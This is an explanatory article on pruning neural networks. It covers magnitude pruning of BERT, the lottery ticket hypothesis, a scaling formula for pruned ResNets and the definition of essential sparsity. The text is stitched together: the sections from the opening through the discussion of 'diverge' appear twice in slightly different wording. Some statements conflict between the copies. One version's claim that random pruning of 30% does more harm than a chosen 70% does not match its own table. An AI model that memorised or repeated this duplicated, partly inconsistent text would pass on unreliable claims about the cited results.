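# Why pruned language models keep their performance at first and then lose it

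## Sub-networks, pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually after training, to make it smaller or reduce the computation needed to run it. The parts are most often single weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output for a given input. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 pruning papers. One of the few findings that held across them was that a network can lose a large share of its weights with little or no loss of accuracy. Removing a small share sometimes improves accuracy, but past some point further pruning reduces it substantially.

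BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, shows both halves of this. Its smaller version has 110 million weights. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, removed between 10% and 90% of them, always taking the weights closest to zero, let the model train a little longer on ordinary text, and then tested it on five language tasks. They repeated the experiment with weights picked at random. The average accuracies, in percent, came out like this:

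| Weights removed | Smallest weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| 90% | 73.4 | 65.7 |

The top row compares two runs of the same intact model, so differences of a tenth of a point are noise. Removing the smaller half of BERT's weights lowers accuracy by one point, and removing a further 40% lowers it by almost thirteen. The choice of weights also matters, since removing 30% at random lowers accuracy more than removing the smaller half.

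### Masks, sparsity and ways of cutting

A sub-network is a copy of a network with some weights fixed at zero. If f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, a sub-network is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where the mask m is a list of ones and zeros as long as θ and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. For example, in a network with the four weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) leaves 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes, here 50%, and density is the share it keeps. A network with four weights has six possible masks at 50% sparsity. For BERT, with 110 million weights, the number of such masks has about 33 million digits, so nobody can try them all, and every pruning method uses a shortcut to choose one.

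Magnitude pruning, the most common shortcut, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The reasoning is that a weight near zero passes on almost none of its input, so removing it should have little effect on the network. The mask in the toy example is the one that magnitude pruning picks. In deep networks, it matters whether the weights are ranked within each layer or across the whole network. In VGG-19, an image network, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. If every layer is pruned at the same rate, the small layers become bottlenecks long before the large ones have too few weights.

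All of this describes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights wherever they are. Structured pruning removes whole units such as attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another), channels or layers. It speeds up the model more, because ordinary chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and handle blocks with scattered zeros poorly. But it gives less precise control over what to remove, and at the same sparsity it typically performs worse than unstructured pruning, according to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023).

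Pruning schedules also differ. One-shot pruning reaches the target sparsity in a single cut. Iterative pruning removes a small share of the weights, retrains the rest to compensate, and repeats. Pruning papers often call the retraining step "fine-tuning", which is confusing because language-model researchers use that term for something else.

Results for different pruning methods are hard to compare. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that a quarter did not compare their method with any other, and that no combination of network and dataset appeared in as many as a third of the papers. Even the advantage over random pruning, which is clear when much of the network is removed, does not always appear when little is removed.

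### Pretraining, GLUE and perplexity

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. In pretraining, they hid 15% of the words or word-pieces in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained the network to guess the hidden ones. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had followed another. They then fine-tuned the network for each job by putting a new output layer on top and training all the weights a little further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning took little compute, with only three passes over the data for each short task and an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips.

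The short tasks came from GLUE, a collection of nine English tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Gordon and colleagues used the five with more than 5,000 training examples. In MNLI the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; in QQP, whether two questions from Quora mean the same; in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; in SST-2, whether a line from a film review is positive; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. A network that gives the same answer every time still scores well above zero on these tests. In the BERT experiment every badly damaged network scored exactly 69.1% on CoLA, as one would expect from a network that does this. The averages at the bottom of the table therefore make the worst networks look better than they are.

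Larger language models usually get a different measure, perplexity, which needs no fine-tuning and no labelled task. It is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to a test text, scaled by the text's length. For N words,

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N).

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates perplexity with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of about 1.9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, which pretraining reduces, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by roughly a tenth, whatever its starting level. Lower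 perplexity usually goes with better results on tasks but does not guarantee them.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning a trained network shows that a small network can hold what a large one has learned. But when researchers gave a pruned network new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually reached lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, attributed this to the new weights. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller sub-network that, trained alone from those same starting values, performs as well as the whole network and takes no longer to train.

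Let θ₀ be the starting weights. The full network f(x; θ₀) reaches its lowest validation loss after j steps of training, with test accuracy a. The sub-network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained on the same data with the mask m held fixed, reaches its lowest validation loss after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis predicts that, for some mask m, j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m has far fewer ones than the full network has weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a sub-network a winning ticket because, among the many sub-networks in a large network, it happened to get good starting weights.

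Their way of finding one runs as follows.

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove the smallest of the trained weights and record the choice in a mask.
4. Rewind: put each surviving weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Train the sub-network from there, and return to step 3 until it is as small as wanted.

Suppose the weights of the earlier toy network started at 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and training changed them to 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6. Pruning half of them and rewinding the rest gives 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.4. The ticket keeps none of the trained values, so training has contributed only the choice of which weights stay.

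In the main experiments, each round removed about 20% of the surviving weights, so about 0.8^k of the weights remained after k rounds, or 51% after three, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Finding a small ticket therefore takes many full training runs, one per round. Frankle and Carbin also tried a variant that seemed to need less compute, which carries the trained weights from round to round and rewinds only once, at the end. Rewinding after every round preserved accuracy down to smaller network sizes.

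"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" first tested pruning on Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. (The paper uses "sparsity" for the share of weights kept, the reverse of the usual sense.) The network improved at first as it shrank. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and with 13.5% left, its test accuracy was about 0.3 points higher. The gains then shrank with further pruning. At 3.6%, the pruned network performed only as well as the full one, and at 2.9% it performed worse.

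The control experiment kept the masks but redrew the starting weights at random. These networks learned more slowly with every cut, and their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights were left. The tickets with their original starting weights didn't fall below it until they were about a seventh of that size. With 21% of the weights left, the original ticket was half a point more accurate than the redrawn network and reached its lowest loss 2.5 times as fast. Half a point is a larger difference than it would be on a harder task, because nearly every network does well on handwritten digits.

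Three somewhat larger networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, showed the same pattern with bigger margins when trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). Their best tickets beat the full networks by 3.3 to 3.5 points, and all three stayed above the original accuracy until about 2% of the weights remained. The control results were less clear than with Lenet, because in two of the three networks, redrawing the weights kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly under moderate pruning. Under heavier pruning, the redrawn networks lost accuracy faster than the tickets did, as with Lenet.

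One-shot pruning also found winning tickets. On Lenet, these were more accurate than the full network with as little as about 5% of the weights left, but at small sizes they trained more slowly and were less accurate than tickets found by iterative pruning.

The procedure was less reliable on deeper networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, it found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate (the size of each training step), and the sub-networks did no better than ones with redrawn starting weights. When Frankle and Carbin raised the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, it found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. On ResNet-18, another image network, they never found settings that worked at the original learning rate. Later work mostly avoids this problem by rewinding the weights to their values slightly after the start of training.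 Frankle's MIT doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, states the claim for weights taken from early in training.

Liu and colleagues had reported that pruned networks train well from fresh random weights, which seemed to contradict the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin confirmed the result on VGG-19 when they removed up to 80% of the weights, the most that Liu and colleagues had removed. The original starting weights mattered only when they removed more. Frankle and Carbin suggest that a network with enough spare weights can still train well after being pruned and given new random weights, but a heavily pruned one needs its original starting weights.

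It is less clear why some starting weights work better than others. Frankle and Carbin found that in Lenet, the weights that end up in the ticket move further during training than the rest, which is evidence against the idea that they start close to their trained values. Choosing the ticket without training, by keeping the weights that start out largest, did even worse than redrawing the starting weights. The exact starting values do not seem to matter much either, since adding random noise half as wide as their original spread hardly changed the result. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied a small artificial network whose internal features they can read off exactly. They found that winning tickets do start near their final form if distance is measured between the features that the weights encode. Individual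 weights could then move a long way while the features barely change. Whether this holds in networks of useful size is an open question.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that training a large network works because it mostly amounts to training a well-initialized sub-network inside it, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate sub-networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that winning tickets exist broadly, but notes that nobody has a workable method for finding them before training. Finding one therefore still requires training the large network, which undercuts the hope that the hypothesis would lead to training with less compute.

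### Two meanings of "diverge"

When people say that pruned networks diverge past some sparsity, they may mean that a sub-network performs worse than the full model. I'll call this the gap. They may also mean that sub-networks of the same size perform differently from one another, which I'll call the spread.

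## Sub-networks, pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually after training, to make the network smaller or reduce the computation needed to run it. The parts are most often single weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output for a given input. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 pruning papers in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020). One of the few findings that held across the papers was that a network can lose a large share of its weights with little or no loss of accuracy. Light pruning sometimes improves accuracy, but past some point, further pruning substantially reduces it.

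BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, shows both halves of this. Its smaller version has 110 million weights. Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020), in *Compressing BERT*, removed between 10% and 90% of them, always taking the weights closest to zero, let the model train a little longer on ordinary text, and then tested it on five language tasks. They repeated the experiment with weights picked at random. The average accuracies, in percent, came out like this:

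| Weights removed | Smallest weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 87.1 | 83.3 |
| 50% | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 70% | 83.9 | 71.6 |
| 90% | 73.4 | 65.7 |

The top row compares two runs of the same unpruned model, so differences of a tenth of a point are noise. Removing the smaller half of BERT's weights lowers accuracy by one point, and removing a further 40% lowers it by almost thirteen. The choice of weights also matters, because removing 30% at random does more harm than removing a carefully chosen 70%.

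### Masks, sparsity and ways of cutting

A sub-network is a copy of a network in which some weights stay fixed at zero. If f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on an input x, a sub-network is f(x; m ⊙ θ), where the mask m is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For example, if a network has the four weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1) turns them into 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes, here 50%, and density is the share it keeps. Four weights allow six masks at 50% sparsity. For BERT's 110 million weights, the number of masks at 50% sparsity has about 33 million digits, so every pruning method has to choose a mask without trying them all.

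Magnitude pruning, the most common shortcut, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The reasoning is that a weight near zero passes on almost none of its input, so removing it should hardly change the output. In the toy example, it picks the mask above. One can apply the rule to each layer separately or rank all the network's weights together, and the choice matters in deep networks. The first layer of VGG-19, an image network, has 1,728 weights, while its last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. If every layer is pruned at the same rate, the small layers become bottlenecks long before the large ones run short of weights.

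The pruning described so far is unstructured, meaning that it removes individual weights anywhere in the network. Structured pruning removes whole units such as attention heads (the parts of a language model that relate words to one another), channels or layers. It speeds up the model more, because ordinary chips multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but handle blocks with scattered zeros poorly. However, it allows less precise choices about what to remove, and at the same sparsity it typically performs worse than unstructured pruning, according to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023).

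Pruning schedules also differ. One-shot pruning reaches the target sparsity in a single step. Iterative pruning removes a small share of the weights, retrains the rest to compensate for those removed, and repeats. Pruning papers often call the retraining step "fine-tuning", which is confusing because language-model researchers use that word for something else.

Results for different pruning methods are hard to compare. Blalock and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found that a quarter did not compare their method with any other, and that no combination of network and dataset appeared in as many as a third of the papers. Even the advantage over random pruning, which is clear when much of a network is removed, does not always appear when little is removed.

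### Pretraining, GLUE and perplexity

BERT is trained in two stages. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the network by hiding 15% of the words or word-pieces in a corpus of 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and training it to guess the hidden ones. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence had followed another. In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers adapt the pretrained network to a particular job by adding a new output layer and training all the weights a little further on labelled examples. This takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips.

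Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a collection of nine English tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Gordon and colleagues used the five with more than 5,000 training examples. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; in QQP, whether two questions from Quora mean the same; in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; in SST-2, whether a line from a film review is positive; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical. Even a badly damaged network scores well above zero on such tests. In the BERT experiment, every badly damaged network scored exactly 69.1% on CoLA, as one would expect from a network that gives the same verdict on every sentence. The averages at the bottom of the table therefore overstate how well the worst networks perform.

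Larger language models usually get a different measure, perplexity, which needs no fine-tuning and no labelled task. It is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to a test text, scaled by the text's length. For N words,

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N).

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates perplexity with a language of three words, red, blue and green, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely choices at each step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of about 1.9, which is better because lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average loss per word, which pretraining reduces, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss raises perplexity by roughly a tenth whatever its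 starting level. Lower perplexity usually goes with better results on tasks, but does not guarantee them.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning a trained network shows that a small network can hold what a large one has learned. But when researchers gave a pruned network new random weights and trained it from the start, it usually reached lower accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, attributed the lower accuracy to the new weights. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights already contains a much smaller sub-network which, trained alone from those same starting weights, matches the whole network's accuracy in no more training time.

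Let θ₀ be the starting weights. The full network f(x; θ₀) reaches its lowest validation loss after j steps of training, with test accuracy a. The sub-network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained on the same data with a fixed mask m, reaches its lowest validation loss after j′ steps, with test accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and the number of ones in m is far below the number of weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a sub-network a winning ticket because, among the many sub-networks in a large network, it happened to draw good starting weights.

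Their way of finding one runs as follows.

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove the smallest of the trained weights and record the choice in a mask.
4. Rewind: put each surviving weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Retrain the sub-network from there, and return to step 3 until it is small enough.

Suppose the toy network from before had started at 0.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and training had changed these weights to 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6. Pruning half of the weights and rewinding the rest gives 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.4. The trained values are gone, so training has contributed only the choice of which weights stay in the ticket.

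Frankle and Carbin first tested Lenet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. Each round removed about 20% of the surviving weights, so roughly 0.8^k of the weights remained after k rounds, or 51% after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Each round is a full training run, so finding a small ticket takes many of them. They also tried carrying the trained weights from round to round and rewinding only once, at the end, but rewinding every round preserved accuracy at smaller sizes.

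Frankle and Carbin found that pruning Lenet improved it at first. The pruned network, or "ticket", with 21% of the weights left reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and the one with 13.5% left had test accuracy about 0.3 points higher. The gains then shrank with further pruning. The ticket matched the full network at 3.6% and did worse at 2.9%. Frankle and Carbin call the share of weights kept "sparsity", the reverse of the usual sense.

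The control experiment kept the masks but redrew the starting weights at random. These networks learned more slowly as more weights were pruned, and their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, about seven times the size at which the tickets' accuracy did. At 21%, the ticket was half a point more accurate than the redrawn network and reached its lowest loss 2.5 times as fast. Half a point is a notable difference on handwritten digits, where nearly every network does well.

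Three larger networks, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, showed the same pattern with bigger margins when classifying small colour photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Their best tickets beat the full networks by 3.3 to 3.5 points, and all three stayed above the original accuracy until about 2% of the weights remained. The control results were less clear than before. In two of the three networks, redrawing the weights did no harm under moderate pruning and even helped a little, and the redrawn networks did worse only under heavier pruning.

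One-shot pruning also found winning tickets. On Lenet, these were more accurate than the full network down to about 5% of its weights, but at small sizes they trained more slowly and were less accurate than tickets found by iterative pruning.

The procedure worked less well on deeper networks. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, it found no winning tickets at the standard learning rate (the size of each training step). When Frankle and Carbin raised the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, it found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights. On ResNet-18, another image network, they never found settings that worked at the original learning rate. Later work mostly avoids this problem by rewinding the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle's doctoral thesis at MIT, states the claim for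 weights taken from early in training.

Frankle and Carbin's results on VGG-19 seemed to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who had reported that pruned networks train well from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for cuts of up to 80%, the most Liu and colleagues had tried, but found that the original starting weights matter beyond that. They suggest that a network with enough spare weights can still train well after it is pruned and given new random weights, and that only a network pruned much further depends on its particular starting values.

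It is less clear why those values are good. Frankle and Carbin found that in Lenet, the weights that end up in the ticket move further during training than the rest, so they do not start unusually close to their trained values. Keeping the largest starting weights without any training did even worse than redrawing the ticket's starting weights. The exact values do not seem to matter much either, since adding random noise half as wide as the original spread of starting weights hardly changed the result. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied a small artificial setting where they can read off a network's internal features. They found that winning tickets there do start near their final form if distance is measured between the features that the weights encode. Whether this holds for networks of useful size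 is an open question.

Frankle and Carbin also made a bolder conjecture, which they did not test. They proposed that training a large network works because it mostly amounts to training a well-initialized sub-network inside it, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. The hypothesis itself has held up better than the hope that it would allow training with less compute. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) agrees that winning tickets exist broadly, but notes how little progress there has been in finding them before training. In practice, one still has to train the large network to find out which small one would have been enough.

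### Two meanings of "diverge"

When people say that pruned networks diverge past some sparsity, they may mean that a sub-network performs worse than the full model, or that sub-networks of the same size start to perform differently from one another. Here, the gap is the difference in performance between a sub-network and the full model, and the spread is the difference in performance among sub-networks of the same size.

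In the BERT experiment, the spread between the two pruned models grows well before the magnitude-pruned model loses much performance. At 50% sparsity, the magnitude-pruned model has lost one point, while the randomly pruned model is already 7.4 points behind it. At 70%, the magnitude-pruned model has lost 3.3 points and the spread is 12.3. At 90%, the spread narrows to 7.7 because the magnitude-pruned model is failing too. A small spread can therefore mean that every sub-network of that size is good or that every one is bad.

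The threshold, the sparsity beyond which performance falls much faster, therefore also depends on how the weights to remove are chosen, not just on the model. BERT's accuracy has a long flat stretch under magnitude pruning but almost none under random pruning, where it is down 0.8 points at 10% sparsity and 2.4 points at 20%.

On Lenet, the gap between a winning ticket and its redrawn twin comes from their starting weights, since both have the same mask. Frankle and Carbin also compared the redrawn twins with sub-networks whose masks were random too. On Lenet the twins did better, so the mask helped even without the original weights. On the convolutional networks there was no significant difference, so the mask gave no clear advantage without those weights.

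### What pretraining changes

In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, θ₀ is random noise that contains nothing about digits or photographs, so the ticket learned everything it can do during retraining. The procedure can also work on language models that start from random weights. In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) applied it to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that they trained from scratch on Wikipedia text, and could remove up to 60% of the weights without significantly increasing its loss on held-out text.

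In a pretrained model, θ₀ comes from training on billions of words, so rewinding to it restores learned knowledge as well as a good starting point. The mask determines which of that knowledge is kept. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) adapted the lottery ticket definitions to pretrained models in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*. A sub-network is matching if it scores at least as high as the full pretrained model after the same fine-tuning on the same task. A matching sub-network is a winning ticket if its surviving weights also start from their pretrained values. BERT has winning tickets at sparsities of 40% to 90%, depending on the task.

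Gordon and colleagues ran a test that separates the loss of knowledge from the loss of capacity. They set the pruned weights to zero once, then let them grow back during fine-tuning instead of holding them at zero. This restored the network's full size, so it had lost only what those weights had stored. At 50% sparsity this barely helped, with an average accuracy of 86.4 against 86.2 for ordinary pruning. At 90% it raised accuracy from 73.4 to 77.9, still more than nine points below the intact model, even though the regrown networks fitted their training examples as well as the intact one did. Fine-tuning on a few thousand or a few hundred thousand labelled examples cannot restore what the model learned from billions of words.

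The reverse experiment keeps every pretrained weight but restricts which ones training can change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on problems whose answers a program can check, such as school mathematics. They let a random 1% of the weights change and froze the rest at their pretrained values. Nearly all of the 20 random selections, or masks, that they tried did as well as training every weight, or better, although any two masks had almost no weights in common. Performance held up until only about 0.05% of the weights could change, and fell sharply at 0.01%. They argue that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behaviour only slightly and in few independent directions (they estimate about 44 for one model and task), so almost any large enough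 random set of weights can produce the change. The models were small and the runs short, and the masked runs collapsed more often than ordinary ones. The experiment also tested only how many weights training has to change. It doesn't show how many can be removed, because the model still used the frozen 99% for every answer.

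## The shape of the curve from the full model down to the smallest sub-network

Gordon and colleagues measured BERT at a few sparsities, enough to see that its accuracy falls slowly at first and quickly later. Finding the shape of this curve requires pruning many networks in small steps until they stop working. Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2021) did this in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales* with ResNets, image classifiers whose depth (number of layers) and width (number of channels per layer) are easy to vary.

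Like Frankle and Carbin, they used iterative magnitude pruning and removed 20% of the remaining weights each round. But they ranked the weights across the whole network, and they reset the surviving weights to their values after ten passes over the training data rather than to their starting values. Some networks went through as many as 40 rounds, which leaves about one weight in 7,500. They tried 152 combinations of depth, width and amount of training data on CIFAR-10, and 15 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Each round yields a sub-network, so they got 4,301 measurements on CIFAR-10 and 274 on ImageNet.

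### Three regions and a formula

Plotted on logarithmic axes, the curves of error against density all had a similar shape. As density falls, the error at first stays close to the full network's, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call the low-error plateau. Then it rises along a straight line, which on logarithmic axes means a power law. Error is proportional to d^(−γ), where d is the density, so every halving of the density multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^γ. Finally the error levels off again on a high-error plateau. This plateau includes only networks that do better than guessing, because Rosenfeld and colleagues excluded the rest.

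One formula covers all three regions:

error = e₀ × [(d² + p²(e₁/e₀)^(2/γ)) / (d² + p²)]^(γ/2)

Here e₀ is the error of the full network, e₁ the error on the high plateau, γ the steepness of the power law, and p the density around which the power law gives way to the high plateau. It is easier to read with b = p(e₁/e₀)^(1/γ), a density higher than p:

error = e₀ × [(d² + b²) / (d² + p²)]^(γ/2)

If d is much larger than b, then b² and p² are negligible compared with d², so the fraction is close to 1 and the error is about e₀. If d lies well between p and b, the fraction is close to b²/d² and the error is about e₀(b/d)^γ, which is the power law. If d is much smaller than p, the fraction is close to b²/p² and the error is about e₁. So b marks the first bend, where the decline begins, and p marks the second.

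For each network, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured e₀ and fitted the other three numbers to the pruning curve. On CIFAR-10, the predicted errors deviated from the measured ones by a relative average of less than 2%, with a standard deviation under 4%. For a network with a true error of 10%, the formula typically gives about 9.8%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. That is about as close as a prediction can get, since repeating the same experiment with different random seeds gave errors that varied by 3.4%.

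A formula with three free numbers per curve, and with the right behaviour at both ends, ought to fit fairly well. The more surprising result is that one set of constants works for the whole family of networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues drew lines of equal error on a chart of density against depth, and again for density against width. Except among the densest networks, the lines were straight on logarithmic axes, so sub-networks with the same value of

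m* = l^φ × w^ψ × d

have nearly the same error. Here l is the depth, w the width relative to the standard network, and φ and ψ are constants of the network family. Depth, width and density are interchangeable at fixed rates, and a deeper or wider network tolerates a lower density. Replacing d by m* in the formula leaves five constants to fit, and with these the formula predicted all 4,301 CIFAR-10 measurements with a mean deviation still under 2% and a standard deviation under 6%. The amount of training data needs no constant of its own, since it affects the curve only through e₀.

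Pruning researchers commonly report the lowest density at which a network still matches its own unpruned error. According to the formula, that is never the smallest network with that error. Training a somewhat larger network and pruning it past its own plateau, until its error rises to the target, leaves fewer weights. Starting with a network that is much too large leaves more weights than necessary, though. If ψ were 1, a network twice as wide would reach the same error at half the density, but a ResNet's weight count grows with the square of its width, so the wider network would keep twice as many weights. On CIFAR-10, the best weight count predicted by the formula was within 25% of the best one measured.

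Rosenfeld and colleagues note two simplifications in the formula. Light pruning often lowers the error a little, as Frankle and Carbin also saw on Lenet, so the low-error plateau has a slight dip. In the formula the error can only rise as the density falls, which biases the predictions by about 1%. The formula also gives both bends the same shape, which may not be right. The dips matter most for extrapolation. Constants fitted to four small ResNets predicted the error of the larger CIFAR-10 networks with a mean deviation under 7%, but on ImageNet the dips were too large for stable predictions.

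The fit was good for two other kinds of image network, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, on CIFAR-10. It was noisier on a dataset of house numbers, where repeated runs differed by up to 20%. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested no language models, and all their networks started from random weights.

### A smooth curve that looks like a cliff

Take a network with an error of 8% before pruning (e₀), a high plateau at 64% (e₁), γ = 1 and p = 0.005, or half a percent. These values are illustrative. The first bend then lies at b = 0.005 × (64/8) = 0.04, a density of 4%. The formula gives these errors:

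| Density | Sparsity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95% | 10.2% |
| 2% | 98% | 17.4% |
| 1% | 99% | 29.5% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 45.6% |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 59.5% |

Removing the first 90% of the weights raises error by only 0.6 points, but removing the next 9% raises it by another 21. Someone who prunes such a network in steps of ten percentage points will therefore see almost no change for nine steps before the network fails.

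In the density column, the same numbers change gradually, with no sudden shift at any density. Going from 20% to 10% density multiplies the error by 1.06, from 10% to 5% by 1.18, and from 2% to 1% by 1.70. On logarithmic axes, the decline is steepest at a density of 1.4%, where the slope is 0.78. It doesn't reach the full power law's slope of 1 because the two bends are so close together that the curve between them never becomes straight.

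The curve has a cliff because it is plotted against sparsity. A power law in density is proportional to 1/(1 − s)^γ, where s is the sparsity, so it rises steeply as s approaches 1. Each additional percentage point of sparsity removes 1% of the original weights, which is one in fifty of the surviving weights at 50% sparsity and half of them at 98%.

BERT's performance drops much earlier in pruning, so the axis cannot fully explain its drop. On logarithmic axes, the error of the magnitude-pruned BERT rises with a slope of 0.20 between densities of 70% and 50%, 0.30 between 50% and 30%, and 0.46 between 30% and 10%. This bend is also gradual, but it occurs at roughly ten times the density of the bend in the worked example. The location of the bend therefore depends heavily on the network and how it was pruned.

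Within one family of networks, the position of the bend also depends on size. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that e₁ and γ stay about the same as a ResNet grows, while p is inversely proportional to l^φ × w^ψ. If the network in the example doubled this product, p would fall to 0.0025. If its unpruned error also fell to, say, 7%, the first bend would move from a density of 4% to about 2.3%. The larger network can lose a bigger share of its weights before its performance declines, and the decline then happens at about the same rate.

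### Essential sparsity

A smooth curve has no obvious point at which to put a threshold, so someone has to choose one. Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, give a formal definition. Let E(m) be the performance of a sub-network with mask m on some task, after whatever fine-tuning the task requires, and let E(full) be the performance of the whole model. The mask is at the essential sparsity for that model and task if

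- E(m) ≥ E(full) − ε, and
- E(m′) < E(full) − ε, where m′ is the same mask after a further cut that removes a small share ρ of the kept weights.

The essential sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask m. Jaiswal and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 1%. They removed the smallest weights of a pretrained model in one shot and then fine-tuned the rest, so a given sparsity has the same mask for every task. The turning point still differed from task to task, and it was sharper in vision models than in language models.

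The informal description of essential sparsity is a sharp dropping point, beyond which performance declines much faster. The formal definition requires only that the curve cross the tolerance line. A model that lost a tenth of a point of accuracy for every point of sparsity, in a straight line, would have an essential sparsity of 10% at a one-point tolerance, although its performance would decline no faster after that. A reported essential sparsity therefore gives the amount one can remove for a given loss of accuracy, but one needs the rest of the curve to see whether there is a sharp drop.

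The threshold also moves with ε. On the worked curve, it comes out as follows:

| Tolerance (points of error) | Threshold (sparsity) | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 92% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 3.1% |

These sparsities look fairly similar, but the smallest of these sub-networks is about an eighth the size of the largest. Near the plateau the extra error is roughly γe₀b²/(2d²), so a tolerance four times as strict requires twice as many weights. BERT's threshold shifts in the same way, from about 50% sparsity to 70% when the tolerated loss rises from 1 point to 3.3.

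Very strict tolerances are unreliable because results vary between runs. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' repeated runs, the error varied by 3.4% of its value, which is nearly 0.3 points for a network with 8% error. A threshold defined by a loss of 0.1 points would then depend largely on the random seed, unless the results were averaged over many runs. One percentage point is a sensible compromise for models like these, but it is a convention, and papers that use different tolerances can report quite different thresholds for the same model.

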